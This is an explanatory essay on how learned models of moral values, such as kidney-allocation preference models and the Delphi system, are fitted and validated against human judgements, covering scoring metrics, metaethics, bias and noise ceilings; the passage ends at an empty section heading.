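# Validating a learned model of human values against human judgements

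## What a learned model of values is and what could be validated

A learned model of values is a statistical model fitted to people's moral judgements so that it returns a verdict, rating or preference on cases nobody has judged yet. The judgements may be about which of two patients should receive a donor organ, or whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Developers use a similar model, called a reward model, to score the outputs of AI systems during training. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) adopts a classification from earlier work in which learning from judgements is a "bottom-up" way of building ethics into a machine, while the "top-down" way is to start from an ethical theory and program it in. Bottom-up learning is attractive because ethicists defend many theories and nobody has a good way to justify choosing one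 for everybody.

A programmer who implements utilitarianism can check the program against the theory, but someone who fits a model to human answers can check it only against more human answers. It is not obvious what agreement with those answers would prove.

### From answers to weights

Researchers commonly ask people to sort a described act into a category, such as wrong or not wrong, to rate it on a scale, or to choose between two options. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a study of how language models judge people who have done more than one thing, used all three formats to check its materials. Three annotators labelled 229 acts by the kind of moral concern involved and rated the intensity of each, and other participants then said which of two people was morally better. Labels don't record degree, ratings are comparable only if people use the scale alike, and a choice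 between two options gives only their order.

Choices between pairs matter most here, because a simple formula turns them into numbers. The running example is deciding which of two patients gets the one available kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider. They kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour (drinking, in the survey) and general health. Then 289 other people chose between all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients, making 8,092 choices in total. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0% of comparisons, while the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

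To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every option has a positive score p, and option A beats option B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). If p is written as exp(u), the same rule becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) is the value that the model assigns to option A. Only the difference between the two values counts, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three patients and 100 judges per pair. The judges pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, and these imply 64, 71 and 59. The match is close but not exact, because two free numbers (the first score is fixed at 1.00) have to cover three percentages.

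A model with a separate score for each patient cannot predict choices involving a new patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the score a weighted sum of the patient's features. In an invented example, the weights are 0.1 for each year of life the transplant would add and 0.6 for each dependant. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, so u(A) = 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependant, so u(B) = 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. The difference is 0.4, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that about 60% of people choose A.

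The weights are made up, but the dilemma comes from a study by Boerstler and colleagues. Participants chose between a patient who had one elderly dependant and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had none and would gain 20. The first patient received 52.9% of the choices, though the two also differed in waiting time, working hours and body weight, and some participants changed their answer from one session to the next.

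The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary weights and computes a penalty for each choice a person made, which is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. If a respondent picks B, to which the model gave 0.40, the penalty is about 0.92; if she had picked A, it would have been 0.51. The procedure then shifts each weight in proportion to the error and to the difference between the patients on that feature. A choice of B lowers the weight on life-years and raises the weight on dependants. When 60 respondents in 100 choose A, the shifts cancel exactly (60 × 0.4 against 40 × 0.6), so this pair leaves the weights unchanged.

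However, one pair is not enough to determine two weights. A weight of 0.04 per life-year and a weight of zero per dependant also give a difference of 0.4, and so the same 60%. Telling such models apart requires many pairs with different mixtures of features.

The 60% can also describe either a population or one person. Freedman and colleagues pooled all their respondents, and with that approach the figure is the share of a population that picks A. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that using one set of scores assumes people are sufficiently alike, when the survey answers varied greatly. Later work on kidneys often fits one model per person, and the 60% is then the chance that this respondent picks A when asked on some occasion.

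### Three claims about one model

Calling the kidney model "accurate" or "aligned with human values" could mean any of three things. The *prediction claim* is that the model's verdicts match those that specified people would give. The *explanation claim* is that the model represents the values or reasons that produce those verdicts. The *moral claim* is that the verdicts are morally correct.

A model can predict people's judgements correctly while misrepresenting how they reach them. Suppose that respondents care whether a patient has dependants but not how many. If every patient in the survey has one dependant or none, a weight of 0.6 per dependant fits their judgements perfectly. Patient C, who was not in the survey, has 10 years to gain and three dependants. The model scores C at 2.8 and predicts that 69% of respondents will prefer C to A. But respondents see no difference between C and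 B, so 60% of them still prefer A. The survey could not have revealed the model's mistake because no patient in it had more than one dependant.

Some people do think this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation, three of whom treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, then built a model that could learn such habits. It transforms each feature, for instance by cutting it off at a threshold, and then adds up the results. They compared it with ten established kinds of model on choices not used to fit the models. On the first of two sets of real kidney judgements, the new model and a plain logistic regression (a weighted sum, as in the running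 example) both averaged 90% correct. On the second, the new model scored 90% and the regression 89%.

The models are almost equally accurate but describe people quite differently. For one participant, P4, the regression showed that dependants and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The new model also showed that going from no dependants to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that years gained counted only when the patient had no dependants. The new model was right 78% of the time and the regression 76%. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, was right only 70% of the time but still found both patterns that the regression missed.

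P4 is limited evidence, because the standard of comparison there is the new model's own picture of P4's reasoning. A simulated chooser is better evidence, because Cousins and colleagues wrote its rule. The rule gave one point each for the greater gain in life, having any dependants, and spending more than six years on the waiting list, and added random noise. Their model recovered the two thresholds and predicted 76% of the choices, while the regression missed the thresholds and still predicted 74%.

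Even a model with the right thresholds may not capture the reasons for people's judgements. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought time on the waiting list was important, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had already suffered on dialysis, and some thought it was only fair to put those who had waited longest first. A model can represent all three reasons with a single weight on years waited. But the reasons support different judgements when a case includes new information, for example that the patient who has waited longest is in stable health and can safely wait longer.

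Even if the explanation claim is true, and people do trade one dependant against six years of life, as weights of 0.6 and 0.1 imply, the moral claim may still be false. Some of the interviewees thought that counting dependants treats people without children unfairly. If they are right, the model accurately describes a common mistake. This matters because such scores can affect who gets a kidney. When Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, the most favoured kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. They took no position on whether that result counts for or against such prioritising.

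One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. A model with the morally correct weights would predict the judgements of a prejudiced population badly. A model that correctly explains people's choices can also have modest accuracy. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of choices about humanitarian aid, was tested on a synthetic population in which the researchers had set the importance of seven criteria. It recovered the ranking of the criteria perfectly, but its choice accuracy was 70.6%. The kidney pair shows how this can happen. If respondents split 60 to 40 in favour of A, a model with their exact weights can do no better than predict A every time, and it will be wrong about 40 people in 100.

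In a planted population, the explanation claim can be checked against the known weights, but real respondents' weights are unknown. Planting cannot test the moral claim even in principle, because it determines what the simulated people value, not whether they ought to value it.

### Judgements, preferences and values

Computer scientists tend to call all these data "preferences". *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses the word only for consistency with that literature and warns that eliciting moral preferences differs from eliciting other kinds. This difference matters for validation.

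A judgement is a verdict on a case, such as that patient A should get the kidney. It can, at least apparently, be mistaken. A preference ranks options by what somebody wants or would choose. A man whose sister is patient B may prefer that she get the kidney while judging that A should have it. For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* receive the organ, not to whom they would give it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) also separates what is morally right from what people would probably do, and reports that language models' "should" and "would" answers diverge. The Bradley–Terry formula works equally well with either kind of answer, so fitting it will not reveal whether the two have been confused. If a model is trained on what people would do and then tested on what they think is right, the test measures something the model was not trained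 to predict.

Values lie further back. A value is a consideration that a person treats as counting for or against options across many cases, and Keswani and colleagues found six in their interviews:

- how much the patient stands to gain
- how urgent the need is
- how many other people benefit
- whether the patient will look after the organ
- whether the patient has behaved irresponsibly in the past
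- fairness

Most participants combined several. None of the six is a feature in the survey, so a researcher has to infer them from choices, which also reflect shallower habits and preferences. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the patients for half of their respondents, so that a habit of picking the patient at the top would not be mistaken for a moral view. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses options that each combine a value with a shallower preference, and someone who picks such an option may be following either.

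### What could make the moral claim true

Whether the moral claim can be true, and what would count as evidence for it, depends on one's view of metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's beliefs or attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls such facts stance-independent. On this view, if patient A should get the kidney, A should get it even if every respondent picks B.

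Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are. *Moral naturalism* holds that moral properties are natural properties, which can be studied empirically. The standard example identifies goodness with pleasure, which would make the kidney question a very hard question about how much pleasure each transplant would bring. There is no agreed account of "natural", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but natural facts are usually taken to be those we can learn about through scientific methods. *Moral non-naturalism* is also realist, but it holds that moral properties are a kind of their own, neither natural nor supernatural. It also holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* roughly puts it, that moral philosophy is fundamentally autonomous from the natural sciences.

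*Anti-realism* is a family of views that deny there are moral truths independent of our attitudes or standpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* names three. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth, and that calling stealing wrong expresses disapproval of it. Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist regards claims about what God wants. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as a diamond's price does, unlike its chemical composition. An error theorist would therefore say that the moral claim is false of every possible kidney model, while a non-objectivist could say that people's attitudes may be part of what makes it true.

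Relativism, the view that moral truth varies with the person or group, is a separate matter from these labels, and a realist can accept it. Some philosophers also call a theory naturalist when it makes goodness depend on what people approve of, but here "naturalist" refers only to the realist version.

The distinction between moral concepts and moral properties is also relevant throughout the debate. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) began modern metaethics, separated theorising about which things are good from theorising about the concept "good", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A moral *concept* is what a person grasps in understanding the word "wrong", while a moral *property* is whatever wrong acts have in common that makes them wrong. The standard comparison is with "water" and "H2O", which refer to the same substance but differ in meaning, and nobody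 could have found out that water is H2O by reflecting on the word. Synthetic naturalists expect investigation to reveal what moral properties are in the same way. Analytic naturalists think moral claims mean the same as certain complicated claims about the natural world, so analysing the concept would reveal the property.

The difference matters in practice for a fitted model. Suppose we fit one to how people used the word "water" before there was any chemistry. Its labels would match theirs for rain and rivers, and just as reliably for any other clear liquid they had mistaken for water. A near-perfect score would show that the model follows their use of the word. Somebody would have to test the liquids to learn whether the model picks out H2O.

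## Predicting judgements the model has not seen

A model can reproduce every judgement in its training data and still fail to predict new ones. If Freedman and colleagues had given each of their 28 pairs of patients its own number, the model would have matched the survey exactly but could not have predicted judgements about a 29th pair. Researchers therefore split the data, usually at random, fit the model on the larger part and score it on the rest. The rest are *held-out judgements*, which are human judgements used only to test the model. Many researchers also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, because anyone who tries fifty versions on the test set and reports the best one has in effect fitted the model to the test set.

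However, the held-out cases in a random split come from the same survey as the others, so they have the same gaps. Even a very large test set would not reveal the kidney model's mistake about patient C, who has three dependants, because no held-out patient would have more than one. To find it, a researcher would have to hold out a kind of case, for instance by fitting the model on patients with at most one dependant and testing it on patients with several. To test whether the model works for people who contributed nothing to it, the researcher would have to hold out whole respondents rather than single answers.

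### Scoring the predictions

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of held-out cases where the model's label matches the human one. It misleads when most cases have the same label. If people labelled 80 of 100 acts "wrong", a model that outputs "wrong" every time is 80% accurate without having learned anything about the acts.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance if the model and the people kept using each label as often as they do, but independently of each other:

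kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the model that always outputs "wrong", chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For a model that is 90% accurate and, like the people, labels 80 of the 100 acts "wrong", chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The second model is ten points more accurate than the first, and its agreement with people is more than two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

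Accuracy and kappa both ignore how confident the model was. *Log loss* takes confidence into account by averaging the logarithmic penalty from the fitting procedure over the held-out cases. For the kidney pair that splits respondents 60 to 40 in favour of patient A, one model might give A a probability of 0.60 and another 0.99. Both pick A, so both are 60% accurate. But the first has a log loss of 0.67 and the second 1.85, because the second gave a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that 40% of respondents chose. A model that gave A and B equal chances would score 0.69, which is far better than the overconfident model.

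A model is *calibrated* if outcomes happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, people should make about 60% of the choices to which it gives a 60% probability. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. In the earlier example, a model that gives every act an 80% chance of being labelled "wrong" is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish theft from charity.

None of these scores means much without knowing the best score any model could reach, given how variable human judgements are (the noise ceiling).

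### The Delphi experiment

Delphi is the most prominent large-scale attempt to predict everyday moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in a 2021 preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, which they later revised, and published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) with a phrase such as "it's rude". Discretionary means that the choice is up to the person. In a second mode, it takes a moral statement and returns agreement or disagreement.

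The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements. Most come from Social Chemistry, an earlier dataset of rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Crowdworkers wrote these rules about situations taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Smaller shares come from a set of short moral stories, a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and ETHICS, a benchmark of clear-cut cases.

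The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues turned them into about 1.45 million entries by writing each action both as a statement and as a question, with and without its background situation, and by adding automatically negated versions of the rules ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"). This kind of expansion makes a model less sensitive to wording, but it also makes it harder to separate training data from test data, because a test item is hardly unseen if the training data contain the same action phrased as a question.

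Jiang and colleagues did not recruit the original annotators and had no direct access to them. Based on information reported with the source datasets, they describe the annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The model started as T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, which had already had extra training on commonsense questions. The team trained it on about 1.39 million entries and kept back roughly 140,000 each for validation and testing.

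Jiang and colleagues present their headline result, 92.8%, as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels, but the preprint's breakdown suggests it is the rate at which crowdworkers found those predictions plausible. New crowdworkers read Delphi's phrases for a sample of 1,000 items from each mode and judged whether each phrase was plausible, with a majority of three deciding. They accepted 91.2% of the phrases about situations and 94.3% of the verdicts on statements, which average to 92.8%. Accepting an answer is easier than giving the same answer unprompted. For example, someone who would have called ignoring a friend's phone call "fine" may still find "it's rude" plausible.

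The preprint also reports Delphi's accuracy, the share of held-out items on which its label matched the recorded one. The kappas below are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that Delphi uses each label as often as the annotators did.

| Held-out task | Always giving the commonest label | Delphi | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 40.6% | 80.4% | 0.70 |
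| Bad or not bad | 66.1% | 93.5% | 0.85 |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 50.0% | 98.0% | 0.96 |

Delphi clearly learned a great deal about these annotators on every row, but some rows are harder tests than others. Merging "good" with "discretionary" removes about two thirds of Delphi's errors, so most of its mistakes were confusions between what people praise and what they merely permit. The team merged the two because the boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. That is reasonable, though a model of values should also get right the difference between a duty, a kindness and a matter of taste. The 98.0% comes from the easiest test, because half of the statements are rules with the verdict flipped. Rejecting one only requires detecting that the verdict is the wrong word for the action, such as "rude" for protecting someone's feelings.

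Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400, and 93.2% when trained on all of them. This suggests that most held-out items were easy for a model already trained on a lot of English text, and that the remaining 99.9% of the data helped with a small minority of harder ones.

### The comparison with GPT models

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with general-purpose language models that had no training on the Norm Bank. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. With no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. The team concluded that general training and alignment do not fully equip language models to predict human moral judgement, and that developers need to teach this explicitly.

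GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its score is no guide to what current models can do. These comparisons also favoured Delphi, which had been trained on over a million labelled entries in the same format as the test, while GPT-4 had to infer where these particular annotators drew the line between good, discretionary and bad. GPT-3's results show how much this can matter. On the two-way task, a prompt with thirty examples raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 68.9%. The lower figure is worse than always giving the most common label, so it is probably a poor measure of what GPT-3 knew about morality.

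GPT-3's 60.2% without examples is its average agreement with recorded labels, whereas Delphi's 92.8% is an average of crowdworkers' ratings of its phrases. Delphi scores higher on either measure, so the mismatch does not change the ranking. The safest reading of the gap is that training on a group's answers helps a great deal in predicting that group's answers. The gap is weak evidence that Delphi had the better "moral sense", which is how the team sometimes described the result.

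### Cases unlike the training data

A stronger test is to change a familiar case and see whether the prediction changes as people's judgements do. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by taking simple acts and adding or changing the context. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was 88.7% accurate on these situations. GPT-3 was 75.4% accurate with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. The team reports a 16.1-point advantage for Delphi, which compares it with the weaker, thirty-example result.

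In the journal version, when added context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's prediction always moved in the same direction, and it also matched the size of the shift 74.5% of the time. This test is better evidence than a random held-out set, because a model that had only learned that mowing the lawn is fine would fail it. However, the set is small, and the people who built Delphi chose which contexts to add. The contexts that researchers find morally interesting are probably ones that people also discuss online.

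Test designers must also decide whether to include questions that divide people. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built ETHICS, one of Delphi's sources, for *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. Its section on commonsense morality has short scenarios by crowdworkers and longer ones from Reddit, and the model must predict whether the narrator did something wrong. The researchers deliberately left out divisive questions, such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes the labels trustworthy, because if nearly everyone agrees that an act is wrong, a model that disagrees has made an error rather than sided with a minority. But even a perfect score doesn't show how the model would judge mercy killing.

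Clear cases also tend to contain easy cues. If "stole" occurs mostly in scenarios labelled "wrong", a model can score well by relying on that word alone. The designers therefore made a second, harder test set by filtering out examples that models could answer too easily. A large drop in score from the regular set to the hard one suggests that a model relied on such cues.

A model that scores well can still make mistakes that people do not. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) found a way of prompting a language model that beat human accuracy on part of ETHICS. They also showed that its errors differed systematically from human errors, so they could easily write examples it got wrong, or change its verdict by slightly altering an existing example. Their models are old too, but on any model, an accuracy score does not show how serious the errors are. Suppose a person and a model each get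 90 of 100 cases right. If the person's ten errors fall on borderline cases and the model's ten include an obvious atrocity, they are equally accurate, but people would trust the model less.

Delphi made errors of this kind. After the team opened it to the public, visitors soon found that it misjudged horrifying acts with a pleasant-sounding purpose, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues note that people rarely get such cases wrong. The Norm Bank did not include them because people ordinarily have no need to ask about them.

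Their remedy was a hybrid system that collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole act, on its parts and on paraphrases of it, and adds verdicts from simple rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another and goes with the majority in that set. Compared with plain Delphi, the hybrid gained 3.7 points on difficult queries from the public and lost 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. A developer who went by the held-out Norm Bank score alone would have picked plain Delphi, despite its worse performance on the difficult queries.

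### Bias, wording and culture

The team also checked whether Delphi affirmed the same rights for everybody. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that people of every identity should have every right, and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall. The rate was 6.07% for socioeconomic identities, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

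Changing the wording of the statements to "should have the right" cut the failure rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. But "have the right" can also be read as describing the world as it is, where some groups are in fact denied some rights. On that reading, part of the 1.3% was not moral error. Either way, Delphi's verdict on a group's rights depended on the word "should", which many users would not think about when typing a question.

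Unlike the other tests, this one measures Delphi against the Declaration rather than against held-out judgements. The team needed an outside standard to detect the bias, because if the annotators had shared a prejudice, Delphi would have scored higher on held-out judgements by reproducing it.

Cultural errors are hard to detect for the same reason. Delphi labelled greeting people with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, so it had picked up some local norms. But it also labelled eating with your left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. Most American annotators would not have known this, so a test set of their judgements could miss the mistake however large it was.

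### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of the Delphi preprint in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They did not dispute that a model like Delphi could predict judgements, and they thought it reasonable to expect a good one to give roughly the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who supplied its data. But they argued that one cannot reasonably expect more than this imitation, and that the project's language and design suggested more.

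Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", and for drinking coffee as a Mormon it was "you shouldn't". The first is about health and the second about religious rules, and neither is obviously a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues reply, in effect, that they included both moral and conventional norms because research in moral psychology has found no coherent line between them. This may justify including the coffee example, but not the soy milk one, since an allergy is not a convention. The mixture matters for validation because health advice and etiquette, if they are easy to predict, can raise a score that people will read as a score for morality.

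Talat and colleagues also objected that the team had described the judgements as diverse without evidence, although the available information pointed to mostly white, North American annotators. The critics were right, and the team largely conceded the point in the journal version, writing that the data represent a limited part of the population and that future work should draw on people around the world.

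The more philosophical objection is that a system which outputs moral verdicts cannot be merely descriptive, because "It's wrong" is guidance on how to act, whatever its makers intended. Jiang and colleagues answer that they designed Delphi to predict judgements, do not endorse every judgement in the Norm Bank, and do not think Delphi is ready to be an authority on how to live. Both sides have a point, because the team's intention determines that they were testing a claim about prediction, but not how users will take the output. A system that returned "most of our annotators would call this wrong" would be descriptive in form as well as in intention, and would lead users to the useful question of who the annotators were.

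Averaging judgements is another problem. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues recall this contest but argue that morality is not an empirical question like the ox's weight, which anyone could check, and that the average judgement often just reflects the majority or the status quo. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A model that learned this prejudice from survey answers would predict people's judgements there accurately.

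Jiang and colleagues reply that research finds important similarities between moral systems across societies, which leaves room for widely shared norms that a model could learn. They also accept that crowds can be prejudiced, so they want general principles to correct the patterns found in people's answers, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In their preprint, they add that collecting and refining common judgements is worthwhile whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, the refining may lead towards them.

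The second reply is more persuasive as a plan than as a defence of the 92.8%. The plan depends entirely on correction, which a held-out score penalises. If 70% of annotators approve of turning Roma tenants away, a model that predicts the majority's verdict matches 70 annotators in 100, and a model with the prejudice removed matches about 30. Showing that the second model is better requires a standard other than agreement with those annotators.

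### Which people and which cases

A held-out score measures how well a model predicts the judgements of the people who supplied the held-out data, who in Delphi's case are mainly educated, white American crowdworkers. The score applies to other people only as far as they judge alike, and checking that requires new judgements from them. For example, to learn how well Delphi predicts what people in Sri Lanka think about table manners, researchers have to ask them.

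The score is also an average over a mixture of cases. Delphi's test items are mostly short descriptions of everyday life, in proportions that depend on Reddit, an advice column and the habits of crowdworkers. If 95% of the items are easy, a model can fail on every hard one and still score 95%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model serves users with hard questions, and people seldom consult a moral adviser about easy ones, such as whether to help a friend.

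Improving coverage requires new data. The team selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. Training on the corrections cut the failure rate on the rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Someone had to notice the weak area first, and here the public did, by entering questions missing from the original test set.

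## How noise, change and disagreement limit the comparison

A model that matches 85% of held-out judgements could be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on why the human answers vary. Suppose a survey offers the same two patients on Monday and Thursday, and records a vote for patient A the first time and patient B the second. If one respondent gave both answers, she may have misread a line or lost concentration on one of the days. No model can predict such momentary errors, so they limit every model's score. She may instead have thought it over and changed her mind, in which case a model fitted to Monday's answers is out of date and needs new data. Or the survey may have shown her the patients side by side on Monday and one at a time on Thursday. If that changed her answer, the model's score holds only for one way of asking. If the answers came from two different people, they may simply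 disagree, and the researcher has to decide whose answer the model should predict.

### Deriving a noise ceiling

To estimate the noise ceiling (the best achievable score) for one person, researchers can ask her the same questions twice. Suppose she has a settled view on each case, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she departs from it. Suppose also that her errors are independent of each other and symmetric, meaning equally likely whichever option she favours. Her two answers to a question then agree if both express her settled view or if both are errors:

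(1 − e)² + e² = share of verdicts she repeats

If she repeats 85% of her verdicts, the equation becomes 2e² − 2e + 0.15 = 0, and e is about 0.08. (The other solution, 0.92, would mean she usually answers against her own view.) A perfect model, which always gives her settled view, would therefore match about 92% of her answers.

The ceiling is higher than 85% because a retest compares two answers that may each contain an error, while a perfect model adds no errors. A model can therefore match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to hers, a score of 85% against her recorded answers means that it matches her settled view in about 92% of cases.

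The 92% depends on the assumptions, and a repeat rate of 85% is compatible with several other ceilings.

| Why she repeats 85% of her verdicts | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| She has the same chance of error on every case | 92% |
| She never errs on half the cases and repeats 70% of her verdicts on the other half | 91% |
| She never errs on 70% of cases and tosses a coin on the rest | 85% |
| She remembers and copies half of her earlier answers | 82% |
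| She changed her mind on 10% of cases and the rest is error | 97% for a model of her new views, 87% for a model of her old ones |

The second row also covers errors that all go one way, as when she sometimes lets an act pass that she thinks is wrong but never condemns one she thinks is fine. Uneven errors lower the ceiling, but it cannot fall below the repeat rate if the errors are independent. It can fall below that rate if she remembers and copies her earlier answers, because this makes her look more reliable than she is. The last row matters most for validation. Given the same retest figure, one researcher could reasonably conclude that a model scoring 87% is ten points short of perfect, and another that it is a perfect model of what she used to think.

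### How stable judgements about kidneys are

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability by repeating six kidney comparisons in each of ten sessions over two weeks, mixed in with 54 others. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, in which each repeated comparison appeared twice per session.

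Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to the same comparison that match their more frequent answer. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on three comparisons where nearly everybody chose the same patient, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial ones. Five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial comparisons at roughly 10–18%.

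These figures give the share of answers that match a person's usual answer. That share already estimates the ceiling, so it should not go into the formula above, which takes repeat rates. If a person's answers are 86% stable, a perfect model of that person scores about 86%. Even this is slightly too high, since someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would on average look about 59% stable, although the true ceiling would be 50%.

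Wrong clicks explain little of the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time on any repeated comparison. Haste is also a poor explanation. In the running dilemma, between one dependant and ten more years of life, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Participants also changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

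This suggests that many of the changes are close calls, which fits poorly with the idea that people have settled views and sometimes make errors in expressing them. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, a participant who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day and still be following a consistent strategy. The best prediction for that choice is a probability near 50%, which log loss would reward but accuracy would not. Leaving close calls out of the test would raise the ceiling, but it would also remove the cases that reveal most about how a person weighs one feature against another.

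The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so were less precise. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error, models of different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from fitting each model to 60 answers.

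### Telling a change of mind from noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with 60 comparisons per session and six repeats, but with eight features per patient. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the repeated comparisons and was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

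To check how instability affects prediction, they then split participants at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how well models fitted to their different sessions agreed. Neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a small language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points.

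The noise ceiling explains part of this gap. No model can predict random answers, so a higher error rate for unstable people does not show that the models failed to learn what those people value. For the people who were unstable on both measures, prediction errors became more frequent as time passed after training. This is better evidence of real change, because independent errors in people's answers would lower the score by the same amount on any later day. The trend was statistically significant for models trained on three of the first four sessions. But boredom could also explain it if people answered more carelessly with each session.

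The models fitted to people with stable answers also changed, relying on fewer features in later sessions. These people may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people why they changed.

There is some reason to doubt that most changes are reasoned. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgements about whether to sacrifice some people to save others with answers to two standard moral questionnaires. All three were about equally stable, and when people did change their answers, reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain it. The study did not concern kidneys, but it makes it risky to assume that a later answer is better.

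The distinction affects what a researcher should do with conflicting answers. If they differ by momentary error, averaging them gives a better estimate of the person's view. If she has changed her mind, averaging gives a view that she may never have held, and the researcher should refit the model to her recent answers. (Whether her recent answers deserve more weight morally is a separate question, about considered judgement.)

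### The way of asking

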